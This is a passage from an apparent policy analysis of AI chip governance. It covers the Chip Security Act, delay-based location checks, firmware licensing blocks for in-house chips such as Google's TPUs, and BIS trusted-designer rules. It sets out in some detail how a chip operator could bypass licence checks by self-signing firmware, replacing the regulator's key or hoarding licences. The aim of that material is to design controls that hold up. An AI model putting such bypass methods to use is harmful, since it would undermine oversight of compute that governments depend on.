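- periodic statements by an American company, or another entity the Commerce Secretary considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
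- location checks that time signals between the chip and a trusted server
- any other method that can show with significant confidence that the chip has not gone to a forbidden destination

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, describes a similar choice in the March text and points out that any one option is enough if the Commerce Department accepts it. The audits don't have to be random, so a smuggler might have time to move chips back before an inspector arrived.

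The second option suits hyperscalers especially well. To use it, an American company must keep continuous and secure control of the chips, and of their operation, repair and disposal. Google already does this at its own sites. So when Google moves a TPU to Singapore, the export trigger applies, but Google might meet the duty without changing the chip, by certifying that the TPU is still there.

The third option is for a trusted "landmark" server to send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most about 2,000 kilometres and the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is but can't make the reply arrive early. The server must also verify that the reply came from the right chip, usually by checking that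 it was signed with the chip's secret key. Someone who copied the key could reply from somewhere else.

### Why the bill could not authorise licensing

The June text lists actions that it may not be read as directing the Commerce Secretary to take. Four of them rule out the text as the basis of a licensing mandate.

The bill does not direct the Secretary to apply any of its requirements to covered products in the United States. The TPU in Iowa is therefore outside the bill, whether Google uses it, rents it out or sells it to a domestic buyer. The bill does not direct the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", and a licensing block is designed to hinder a chip's function. It also does not direct the Secretary to require hardware changes for location checks, or to place duties on a factory unless it also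 designs the chips in question. The limit on factory duties removes the foundry order as a point of control.

A court would probably find it odd for a department to base a kill-switch programme on a statute that names kill switches as something it does not require. The Secretary might argue that these clauses only list what the bill does not *direct*, and so leave the department free to require more. The bill does let the Secretary require "enhanced" mechanisms later, after a study that includes ways to prevent unauthorised use, and it preserves powers under other laws. Even if the argument succeeded, the programme would cover only exported chips and miss those used domestically.

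According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, earlier drafts of the act would have required a study of additional mechanisms that could verify a chip's workload or restrict what it does, including by slowing it down or switching it off. That study would have produced an official assessment of something very like a licensing block.

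Rehman notes that the March 2026 version also gives Commerce more time to require a basic mechanism, a year instead of the 180 days in the May 2025 version. The study of enhanced mechanisms is now due after two years, and Commerce could take up to two more to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, enhanced mechanisms might not be required until late 2030.

For a pause, the mandate's restriction to exported chips matters more than the delay. Based on shares at the end of 2025, if Google kept half of its TPUs in the United States, a mandate triggered by export would miss about 10% of world compute from TPUs alone. That would use up the entire margin in Buterin's target, and much of the world's Nvidia hardware is also in American data centres.

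### The arguments and the vote

Supporters mainly worry about smuggling. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Each handover between the designer and the final user is a chance to divert a chip. A week before the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Chip Security Act, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to divert Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). Representative Mast, the committee's chairman, argued that a country that exports such chips needs confidence that they won't end up with the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

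The smuggling estimate also shows how much the bill's purpose differs from that of a pause. If the average smuggled chip was about as fast as an H100, Google's TPUs at the end of 2025 had roughly nine times as much compute as the chips that smugglers took into China in two years.

In an August 2025 blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware," Nvidia argued that a built-in means of disabling a chip would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. It compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, replies that the bill concerns a chip's location, whereas the Clipper Chip held keys for decrypting people's communications. Companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or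 tampering.

That is a good answer for location checks but not for a licensing mandate, which would need the kind of switch Nvidia objects to. Someone who stole the signing keys could forge permission to run, which would defeat a pause but wouldn't damage anyone's machines. An attack that stopped the issuers from sending renewals would be worse, because it could shut down everyone's AI systems, including those of hospitals and banks. Longer licences would give operators more time to recover from such an attack, but they would also delay a real pause.

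Rehman assumes that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, also lengthened the deadlines. Other parts of the June text accommodate industry complaints. Commerce must study the costs, the effect on performance and the risk of new vulnerabilities, and it may waive the requirements if they burden American competitiveness and other export powers have not solved the problem. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026) wanted the chip provisions left out altogether and urged Congress to protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry.

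Despite these objections, the committee advanced the bill by 42 votes to 0 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). In July lawmakers moved to add it and two other export-control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes almost without fail each year. China protested (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In mid-November the House and Senate were still negotiating. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the first time for a slate of bills to restrict chip sales to China, which members of his committee wanted in the final package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His endorsement was significant, but it didn't settle whether the final text would include the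 Chip Security Act.

### When in-house chips go on sale

An export trigger might matter more if Google and Amazon sold their chips as Nvidia does, and both have moved in that direction. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million of Google's TPUs. Much of that was cloud rental, but in December Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that Anthropic had also placed two orders with Broadcom for complete TPU racks, worth $21 billion in total. In April 2026 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Google would begin delivering TPUs to selected customers for their own data centres.

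The same customer can rent or buy chips. The Information reported in November 2025 that Meta was in talks to install Google's TPUs in its own data centres from 2027, and in February 2026 that it had agreed to rent TPUs through Google's cloud. Amazon has been slower to sell its chips. It built its Trainium business around cloud rental, but its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders in April 2026 that it was "quite possible" Amazon would sell racks of its chips to other companies in future.

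Most of these sales would not bring the chips under the Chip Security Act. Anthropic's racks stay outside it as long as they are in American data centres, and so would any TPUs that Meta installed in Ohio. The Act would apply only when the chips left the country, and it already covers Google's shipments to its own foreign sites. A sale to a foreign company would change more, because the buyer could not easily comply through a statement by an American company that controls the chips throughout their lives. Commerce would probably want audits or location checks instead.

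Outside sales would also give regulators sales material and published specifications, which in-house chips tend to lack. But Google could still keep an unadvertised version for itself.

### Who should carry the duty

Nvidia has no particular reason to hide violations by the cloud companies that run its chips, so a law could require the chip designer to report the operator's violations. Google both designs and operates its in-house TPUs, so the same law would require it to report its own violations.

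*Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, addresses a similar problem for location checks. It recommends making one entity responsible for knowing where each chip should be and checking that it is there, even if the chip changes hands several times. Otherwise each reseller could assume, or pretend, that the next one was keeping track. The responsible entity could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. In each case, CSET wants a third party certified by BIS to run the landmark servers and the servers that receive reports, to avoid conflicts of interest.

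CSET made this case for exported chips, and it expects location checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs without stopping smuggling. In its simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. CSET still wants inspections to follow up leads. Inspections would also be needed at a company that runs its own chips, because signal timing can confirm that a TPU is in Iowa but not whether it is running without a licence, which is the main question under a mandate.

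Of CSET's three candidates, the designer is the wrong choice for in-house chips. An outside verifier should keep a register that tracks every covered chip from when the packager finishes it until it is destroyed. The designer would have to build in the licensing block and would be liable if the block didn't work. The operator would have to keep the register accurate and run only licensed chips. Google would have both duties for a TPU in its own data centre, but the verifier would check Google's statements against the packager's records and inspections. Control of the chip's firmware keys matters just as much, since a verifier can't trust reports from a chip whose owner can rewrite its software.

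The Chip Security Act has the beginnings of such a register. It would let Commerce record the location and current user of each exported chip, and require information from anyone involved in its design, manufacture, sale or physical security. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory, partly because it could help to verify a future treaty. To do that, the record would also have to include chips that never left the United States.

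The law would need to define "operator" carefully, because one company may own the chips, another may own the building, and a third may run the machines for a customer that trains models on them. The duty should fall on whoever has administrative control of the hardware, since a cloud customer usually can't inspect the chip or change its firmware. If the law named the owner instead, a hyperscaler could transfer its chips to a leasing company with no staff and little money to pay a fine.

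A sale would separate some of these roles again. If Google sold TPUs to Meta, Meta would become the operator, and Google would probably still supply the firmware. Google could then enforce a licence against Meta much as Nvidia could against its customers. The TPUs Google kept would still need an outside verifier.

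## What a custom chip must contain to be licensable

An outside verifier can rely on a TPU's reports only if the chip enforces the licence itself. The circuits for this are small, and many data-centre chips probably have some of them already. The harder problem for in-house chips is deciding who should hold the keys that approve their firmware.

### The licence check, step by step

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a version of offline licensing that runs in firmware, so that some existing chips could use it. Its licences set the allowance in clock cycles. The example licence allows 10^15 of them, which a chip running at 1.5 gigahertz would use up in just under eight days. The check works as follows:

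1. The chip starts up and verifies its own firmware.
2. It looks in its memory for an unused licence. If there is none, it sends an error message and does no computing until the operator supplies one.
3. It compares the identity number in the licence with its own, and checks the signature against the regulator's public key.
4. It compares the licence's serial number with the highest one it has accepted so far. If the new number is higher, the chip records it in memory that nobody can wind back.
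5. It adds the allowance to a meter and starts work. The meter counts down with every clock cycle.
6. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them, and because the aim is only to switch chips on or off, not to tell one kind of work from another.

An owner could save up licences before a pause and use them during it. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that the regulator issue more licences to a chip only after the chip provides signed evidence that it has used its earlier ones.

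That would not work for Buterin's scheme, in which every chip reads the same published signatures. Each week's signatures could carry a week number, and a chip could reject any number not higher than the last. But an owner could leave a chip switched off for a year, save that year's signatures, and run the chip on them for another year. To prevent this, the chip would need a clock that keeps running without outside power and that the owner can't set back. Alternatively, the chip could send out a random number and accept only a licence that included it. Every chip would then need its own licence, so whoever issued the licences could again favour some users, which Buterin wanted to prevent.

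### Three features the check depends on

Petrie's firmware design needs three hardware features, all fairly common in data-centre chips.

| Feature | How it works | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification | The chip starts only with firmware that has a valid signature from the holder of the signing key | An operator loading altered firmware without the licence check |
| Rollback protection | Permanent memory records the lowest firmware version that may run | An operator going back to genuine but older firmware from before the check existed |
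| Secure non-volatile memory | Memory that keeps its contents without power, and that the operator can't rewrite, holds the chip's identity number and the last serial number | An operator using one licence twice, or on many chips |

Designers often build the secure memory from fuses, which a chip can blow but not restore. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of fuse bits to spare. If each licence used one bit, weekly licences over five years would need about 260 bits. A chip with too few spare bits could instead request a new licence each time it starts, using a random number as described above. Firmware verification has no such substitute, because without it the operator can remove the licence check.

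These features stop an operator who tries to bypass them through software. Someone with laboratory equipment and physical access might still defeat them on individual chips, though doing so reliably on thousands would be much harder.

### What is public about in-house chips

Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists firmware verification, rollback protection and a way to revoke signing keys. Petrie infers that the GPU also has secure memory, which rollback protection requires, but couldn't tell how much was free.

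Google has published more about its servers than about the TPU itself. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* describes a small Google-designed controller that acts as a root of trust, the hard-to-alter component on which a machine's other security checks depend. Titan sits in servers, network equipment and other data-centre hardware, where it identifies firmware and measures it by taking a cryptographic fingerprint. The fingerprint lets Google detect the wrong firmware, but Petrie's design needs a chip that also blocks it.

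Google offers stronger protection in Private AI Compute, a service that runs its models on users' private data. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that the service relies on an AMD-based trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that encrypts memory and isolates it from the rest of the machine. Google says its hardened platform for TPU work has "properties comparable to a typical TEE". It also applies its Titanium security architecture to TPUs from the sixth generation onward.

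Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the service. According to NCC Group (2025), ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, including 64 studying selected components in detail. Those components included session encryption, a network relay, a logging system and the source code of a front-end server, but not the TPU's boot code. Academics interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said that hardware companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to stress-test their products.

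Amazon runs Trainium in servers protected by its Nitro system. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that Nitro uses network cards as a security boundary between customers' virtual machines. A network card can do that whether or not the accelerator verifies its own firmware. Meta has said that a control subsystem in its first MTIA chip runs the chip's firmware, and Microsoft has said that the Maia 100's network links support encryption. These statements don't establish whether either chip would start with unsigned firmware.

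| Chip | Security the company has described | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, for comparison | Firmware verification, rollback protection, key revocation | How much secure memory is free for licence records |
| Google TPU, sixth generation onward | Firmware measurement by Titan, a hardened platform for private work | Whether the TPU itself blocks unsigned or outdated firmware, and what secure memory it has |
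| Amazon Trainium | Nitro security in the surrounding server | All three features on the accelerator |
| Meta MTIA | A control subsystem that runs firmware | All three features |
| Microsoft Maia | Encrypted network links | All three features |

A chip with an open question in this table may still have the feature. Hyperscalers have strong reasons of their own to keep tampered firmware out of their data centres, and most of them probably verify firmware somehow. A mandate would have to require every designer to document which features are on the accelerator itself, since features elsewhere in the server are a poor substitute.

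### Security on the host and on the accelerator

*Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced Google's newest TPU system, the TPU 8tx, on November 9, 2026. AMD and Google call it the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing, which protects data while a machine is working on it (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*).

TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* explains that the 8tx combines the existing TPU 8t accelerator with an AMD host, a general-purpose processor that prepares data and passes work to the accelerators. AMD's security feature encrypts the host's memory and extends the protected environment to the TPUs. Before a TPU gets direct access to protected memory, the system checks its identity and security configuration. The TPU, or a security chip beside it, must therefore be able to prove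 its identity, and a licensing scheme would need the same ability. TechRadar notes that key security details remain unpublished.

A TPU that fails this check doesn't receive the customer's data, but it can still do other work. If the licence check ran on the AMD host, an operator could avoid it by connecting the accelerators to a different host. Google already runs the same 8t chip with its own Axion processor as host. Petrie and Aarne likewise say that host-based security in general can give auditors good evidence of which software ran, but can't prevent the operator from running something else. They think such evidence might be enough for domestic regulation, where a large effort to defeat it would be hard to hide.

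A check on the accelerator itself applies whatever the host is. On the 8tx, though, AMD rather than Google signs the firmware of AMD's security processor. Google reviewed that firmware in depth but can't replace it on its own. A mandate could build on this independence from Google, and customers may soon want more of it. Google now has nearly 100 TPU customers, by Vahdat's count, and a company that puts its model on a TPU in somebody else's building wants proof of how the hardware behaves, as a regulator would.

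### When the operator signs the firmware

Firmware verification proves that the holder of a signing key approved the firmware, but not that the firmware contains a licence check. For an in-house chip, the key holder is normally also the operator.

Google could therefore bypass the licensing check even with all three security features working as intended. It could sign a TPU firmware version that omitted the check and install it across its data centres. Rollback protection wouldn't stop this, because the new version would have a higher number than the old one. Google could also keep the check but replace the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware in Petrie's design, with its own. The chips would then accept licences that Google had issued to itself.

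This could also happen by mistake. In 2021 Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on one of its gaming GPUs, and within weeks it accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit.

**An outside key holder.** The simplest remedy is to require two signatures on the firmware, one from the designer and one from an outside body. Google would still write the firmware, and the outside body couldn't install anything on Google's chips without Google's approval. But the body would have to examine every release before signing it, including urgent security fixes. It would have less to examine if it signed only a small part of the firmware that handles licences. Google could then update the rest alone, provided the rest couldn't bypass the licence check. Designers also need some chips that accept unsigned test firmware. The body would have to limit and register these chips, or a company could leave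 thousands of production chips in test mode.

Chip designers already license ready-made circuits from other companies, and a standard licensing block could be one of them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small blocks across each accelerator. Each block would control a simple but essential step, such as sending data left or right at a junction, and would stop working when its allowance ran out. To bypass the licensing, the operator would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

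One block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The regulator's public key is part of the circuit pattern, and firmware only carries messages between the blocks and the licence issuer, so Google could rewrite all of its firmware without removing the licence check.

This is the best protection against a designer that signs its own firmware, but it depends on the chip's layout. Google and Broadcom would decide where to put the blocks, and could leave a route for data that avoided them. Petrie wants auditors to examine the layout and confirm that every data route passes through several blocks. The auditors would also need to know that the factory had built the design they approved. The issuer would also have to sign two billion licences a day in Petrie's illustration, which assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each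 and two licences a day for each block.

Designers may resist even a small block. One security expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* found it very difficult to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security, and changing the security features on an AI chip can delay the whole product.

Caliptra and OpenTitan are open-source designs for roots of trust. Caliptra, which Google and Microsoft founded with AMD and Nvidia, is a block that chip designers can build into their processors. OpenTitan, which Google launched with several partners, exists both as a separate security chip and as a block inside a larger chip. Outside experts can inspect either design for hidden flaws. If several chip designers used the same one, auditors would not have to start again with each chip.

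Neither design currently enforces a licence, and publishing a design doesn't change who holds the signing keys. Caliptra's boot code requires the chip vendor's signature on Caliptra's own firmware and can also require one from the chip's owner. The vendor and owner of a merchant chip would be different companies, but Google would be both for a TPU in its own data centre, so a mandate would have to assign one of the signatures to somebody else.

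**A separate sealed module.** The most ambitious remedy is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that contains the AI chip, its memory and a second processor, called the guarantee processor, which sits between the chip and anything outside the enclosure. The guarantee processor can check whether the chip's work follows set rules and, if its firmware is written to do so, block work that breaks them. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate system wipes the secret keys and can permanently disable the chip.

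The people who set up the module choose who may change its rules, from the chip's owner alone to a group of governments. The processor could also stop the chip unless it received a firmware update about every three months, so that old rules would expire. Ansari notes that the FlexHEG proposals recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra as the basis for this processor. One company could supply the processor and another the enclosure, so Google would not need to control either.

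Petrie and Aarne suggest that outside companies could add the guarantee processor by replacing the network card. That would work less well for TPUs than for most chips, because Google links up to 9,216 seventh-generation TPUs directly to each other, and traffic on those links doesn't pass through a network card. A replacement card could monitor what entered and left such a group, but not the traffic within it. To control each TPU, the guarantee processor would also have to cover the direct links between TPUs, and Google would have to help design it.

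FlexHEG is also a long way from mass production. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype that measures a chip's power use, but in April 2026 Ansari judged that on-chip metering, including FlexHEG, still needed basic research and development. Sealed security modules exist for cryptography, and four of them had the highest US rating for physical protection in April 2025, but their makers did not have to cool anything as hot as an AI accelerator.

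Of these options, the third-party block with a fixed key is the strongest that designers of new in-house chips could plausibly adopt within a few years. Two-signature firmware would be easier to introduce and suit the first generation of chips under a mandate. A sealed module may be worth the effort for an international pause, where governments would be guarding against each other as well as against companies.

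### Chips already in service

A firmware update could add the licence check to finished chips that have the right features. Petrie estimates that a working demonstration would take three months and a more robust version six, and that deployment would be possible within a year. Owners would also have to raise the minimum firmware version on each chip, since otherwise they could reinstall the old firmware.

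In-house chips are in one respect the easiest to update, because the designer already controls the machines. Google could add the check to its TPUs without asking any customers except those that host the hardware themselves. The signing key is again the weakness. A finished chip's boot code checks signatures against the public keys the designer gave it, and an update can't make it require a second signature. An outside body could take over Google's existing key, but nobody could prove that Google hadn't kept a copy unless the key had always been kept in a secure device that doesn't release keys. If a TPU has a spare key slot and can revoke old keys, as Nvidia says the H100 can, Google could replace its old key with one that it shared with the outside body. Whether TPUs can do this is not public.

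Without such a change, a firmware check on installed TPUs would rely on a promise by Google that inspectors could test. That would still be useful inside the United States, where inspectors could compare firmware fingerprints from randomly chosen machines with that of an approved version, and Google would risk heavy penalties for a mismatch. Governments that distrust the US would have less reason to trust the check.

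Hardware would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a new mechanism to the leading accelerators would take one to four years, and that the older generation would stay useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. A firmware check would have to cover most of the combined 3.7 to 7.9 years.

### A shared point of failure

Today a flaw in Nvidia's firmware doesn't affect Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. If every designer built in the same licensing block, one flaw could affect nearly all of the world's AI computing. This is a serious objection to a mandate, and it applies most strongly to standard blocks, which would be the easiest to audit.

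The Center for Cybersecurity Policy shares Nvidia's fear of a built-in weakness, and adds that old chips could keep a flaw for years after designers had fixed it in new ones. It also cites the Clipper Chip, in which AT&T researcher Matt Blaze found a major design flaw in 1994. The flaw let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access to it, but the Center wrongly says that it allowed unauthorised access through the government's backdoor. The closest parallel is therefore an operator who runs a chip without a licence, not an attacker who shuts chips down.

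Sabotage is still a risk, but the proposals reduce it in several ways. A licensing block has no "off" command for an attacker to steal. It stops a chip only when permission runs out, so an attacker who wanted to stop many chips would have to interrupt the renewals or find a flaw in the block. Petrie would issue licences that last for days and, if a connection stayed broken, send new ones by satellite or on physical storage devices. The FlexHEG design keeps the system that disables a chip separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger that system remotely.

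Petrie would also put several kinds of block on the same chip, with different layouts and different cryptography, including some that quantum computers couldn't break and some that use no cryptography at all. A single flaw would then be less likely to let an operator unlock the whole chip. Variety gives less protection against sabotage, because if a chip runs only when most of its blocks work, an attacker who can make one common type fail might stop the chip. Each extra type also needs its own audit. Firmware updates can't change the circuits, which prevents Google from removing the check but also from repairing a faulty circuit.

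Key custody involves a similar trade-off. If three bodies must all sign, as in Buterin's scheme, a thief needs three keys to forge permission, but the loss of one key stops every chip. If any two signatures are enough, a thief needs only two keys, but the chips keep running after one is lost. No single body could then stop the world's chips, a power Buterin wanted each of them to have. Backup keys in several countries would protect against accidental loss without changing the voting rule, but each backup could also be stolen.

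Petrie also suggests different keys for different batches of chips. If ten batches had equal shares of the world's AI compute, one stolen key would free 10% of it, which is all that a pause meant to cut compute by 90% could leave running. More batches would limit the damage further. But when the key is built into the circuit pattern, each new key requires changing at least one photomask. And a thief who broke into the place where the issuer kept all the keys would get the key to every batch.

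## Certifying design houses

Someone would have to confirm that each new chip has a working licensing block before a foundry makes it in volume. No government does this for AI chips today. The closest working precedent is the foundry rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025. Under that rule, a designer's statement about its own chip counts as evidence only if the designer belongs to a group that BIS trusts.

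### When a foundry can take a designer's word

The rule presumes that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip, regardless of what the customer says about it. The law firm WSGR explained in February 2025 that a chip presumed to be in that class needed a licence for export to any country. A low transistor count or a statement from a trusted designer can rebut the presumption.

Suppose Meta orders a video-processing chip on an advanced process. TSMC must initially presume that the chip is an AI accelerator. Meta is a trusted designer, so it can send TSMC a datasheet with the chip's total processing performance and performance density. If both figures are below the 3A090.a limits, the presumption no longer applies and TSMC can ship the chip without a licence. The presumption would still apply if the same datasheet came from a company BIS did not trust.

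A designer's status also matters for chips that really are AI accelerators. BIS's Advanced Compute Manufacturing licence exception lets companies send controlled chips abroad for development, production or storage, provided the recipient is a private company with no base or parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. Since January 2025 the exception has covered 3A090.a chips only if a trusted designer designed them. Designers without trusted status have more trouble moving these chips between foundry, packager and test site.

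### Approved and authorised designers

BIS has two tiers of trusted designer. Approved designers have each passed a review by several government agencies and appear on a published list. Authorised designers qualify automatically if they are headquartered in an eligible location and agree to let the foundry report on them.

The first list of approved designers had 33 names. It included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the chip designers Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras, Apple and Tesla, and the design-service firms Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek. It also included companies that have little to do with AI accelerators, such as Boeing and the payments company Block. Groq and two Taiwanese design-service firms, Alchip and Global Unichip, were not on the list, and they were still absent from the copy dated June 15, 2025, in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 740*.

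A company that wants to join the list must describe its ownership and its ties to governments and militaries, and list the advanced chips it expects to design, with their performance. It must also agree to on-site reviews by US officials. The agencies' End-user Review Committee then considers:

- whether the company has kept to appropriate end uses
- whether it has complied with US export controls
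- whether officials should visit before approving it
- whether it can meet the duties that come with approval
- whether it can guard against misuse and diversion of computing resources
- its relationships with American and foreign companies

The committee also looks at how strict the export controls are in the company's home country. It will not consider a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, because BIS thinks such a company could come under heavy pressure to lie to foundries. Approval has no fixed term, but the company must report material changes, and the government can suspend or revoke the approval.

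To be authorised, a designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of several dozen countries that are mostly US allies and partners. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent can be located in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS expected this tier to cover most designers, since companies in Taiwan and the eligible countries account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue.

An authorised designer goes through a vetting form of 21 yes-or-no questions instead of an agency review. The questions include whether the company lacks a website, has an invalid address, shares technical leaders with a restricted company, or is paying more than the market price. A "yes" that the foundry can't explain is a warning sign, which the foundry has to investigate before going ahead.

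The foundry sends the completed form to BIS in a quarterly report, with the designer's contact details and the name, model number and quantity of each 3A090.a chip it sold to that designer. BIS put this duty on foundries because so few of them can make such chips.

Foundries do not have to file these reports on approved designers. This rule therefore gives BIS a regular count of the AI chips that TSMC makes for a small authorised designer, but not of those it makes for Google, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft. The exemption makes sense if the concern is a shell company buying for China. A licensing mandate, however, would need the hyperscalers' counts most of all, because the register of covered chips has to start with accurate production figures.

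### The deadline at the end of 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant the authorised tier to be temporary. Originally, from April 13, 2026, a designer could be authorised only if it had applied for approved status, and then only for 180 days after applying. Less than a week before that date, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to December 31, 2026. BIS wanted to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process the applications.

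BIS's summary of its November 2026 rule does not mention another extension. If the December 31 cut-off stays in place, a designer that applies that day can remain authorised until June 29, 2027. Companies that applied early are worse off. One that applied on June 1, 2026 and is still waiting would lose its authorised status as soon as the cut-off passes, because its 180 days ran out in November. The treatment of companies founded later is also unclear. The notice requires applications to arrive by December 31, but the regulation seems to let a new designer apply at any time and be authorised for 180 days.

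BIS estimated that the extension would bring in 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers. It expected the requests to add 38 hours of paperwork, or about half an hour each. Such government estimates tend to be low, but the figure suggests that the application requires little technical evidence.

The November 2026 rule makes trusted status more important for some designers. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that small and medium-sized designers without approved status had mostly relied on a foundry's or packager's attestation. BIS no longer allows this for designers located or ultimately headquartered in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or in the five countries, such as Singapore, where the same rule newly requires a licence for advanced chips. The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a front company in Southeast Asia and ordering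 chips just under the transistor limit from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. The January 2025 criteria for authorised status don't include any of those five countries, so a company headquartered in Singapore would need individual approval.

### What survives the end of the AI Diffusion rule

The foundry rule came out in the same week as the AI Diffusion rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. The foundry rule's presumption relied on that worldwide requirement for its force, and the manufacturing exception began as part of the Diffusion rule. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion rule, which left foundries unsure how much of the two rules still applied.

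The November 2026 rule formally repealed the worldwide licence requirement, several licence exceptions and the controls on AI model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule, which puts chips made abroad with American technology under US jurisdiction. The presumption and the two tiers of trusted designer also remain.

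The presumption now matters less because an AI chip no longer needs a licence for every destination, although foundries must still treat an unexplained advanced chip as an AI chip. The requirement applies mainly to shipments to countries of concern and the five added countries, and to companies with parents in arms-embargoed countries. BIS still sorts the world's chip designers, but the sorting now affects fewer shipments. A mandate would have to apply to every covered design wherever the chips are shipped, including chips that Google orders for use in Iowa.

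### What the chip industry asked for

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, accepted the need for export controls in principle but wanted narrower duties. It asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it thought unlikely to be used in AI training. It also objected on practical grounds to how the rule counted transistors and when packagers had to attest.

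Two of the association's requests bear directly on a mandate. One was to exempt prototypes made on "multi-project" wafers, which combine several customers' designs so that the customers can share the cost of a trial run. Each customer typically gets a few hundred dies. If BIS insisted on some control, the association suggested exempting up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per production run for each end user.

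A mandate could probably allow an exemption of that size. Even if all 600 dies were as fast as an H100, they would provide a tiny fraction of the world's AI compute, and prototypes on shared wafers are usually small. But the exemption would need an annual cap for each company and its affiliates. Otherwise a company could order repeated prototype runs and put the chips into regular use.

The association also wanted approval of an American parent company to cover its wholly owned subsidiaries, wherever they were. It argued that the parent is already responsible for compliance, and that foreign competitors would take any business the subsidiaries lost. This matters for in-house chips because hyperscalers may design them in separate companies. For example, the approved list names Amazon.com, Inc., but Annapurna Labs develops Trainium.

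For export control, covering subsidiaries seems reasonable, since Amazon has little reason to let one of them divert chips to China. A mandate should be stricter, because a subsidiary may lack the secure procedures and trained staff that the certificate depends on. The certificate should therefore list the sites and teams that do the design work.

### Why trusting the company is not enough

BIS relies on a trusted designer to state a chip's performance truthfully under the foundry rule, but a licensing mandate would require a regulator to establish that a particular design contains a working licensing block that nobody can bypass. Google could have a perfect export record, answer "no" to all 21 questions on the vetting form, and still send TSMC a TPU design with no licensing block.

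A pause would also change the incentives. Google gains almost nothing by understating a TPU's speed so that someone can smuggle it to China, and it would risk its approved status by doing so. In a pause, however, Google's own data centres would be idle, and a hidden way to run them would be very valuable to the company. BIS's review criteria cover the risk that a company will help others evade the rules, but not the risk that it will evade them for its own benefit.

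A false performance figure is also easier to discover than a secret override in a licensing block, because anyone who gets hold of the chip can measure its speed. A chip with an override behaves normally until somebody uses it. An inspector can withhold the licence and confirm that the chip stops, but if the override responds only to one particular 256-bit number, there are about 10^77 numbers to try. Testing from the outside would never find it, so the inspector would have to look at the design.

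BIS doesn't always rely on an approved designer's own claims, even about a chip's speed. The January 2026 rule on chip exports to China, in the Federal Register, requires an independent laboratory in the United States to verify the chips' performance as a condition of every shipment. This applies even to Nvidia, which has been on the approved list from the start and whose H200 was the main chip the rule was meant for. The US government therefore already checks both the product and the company for the shipments that concern it most.

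### Company, design or finished chip

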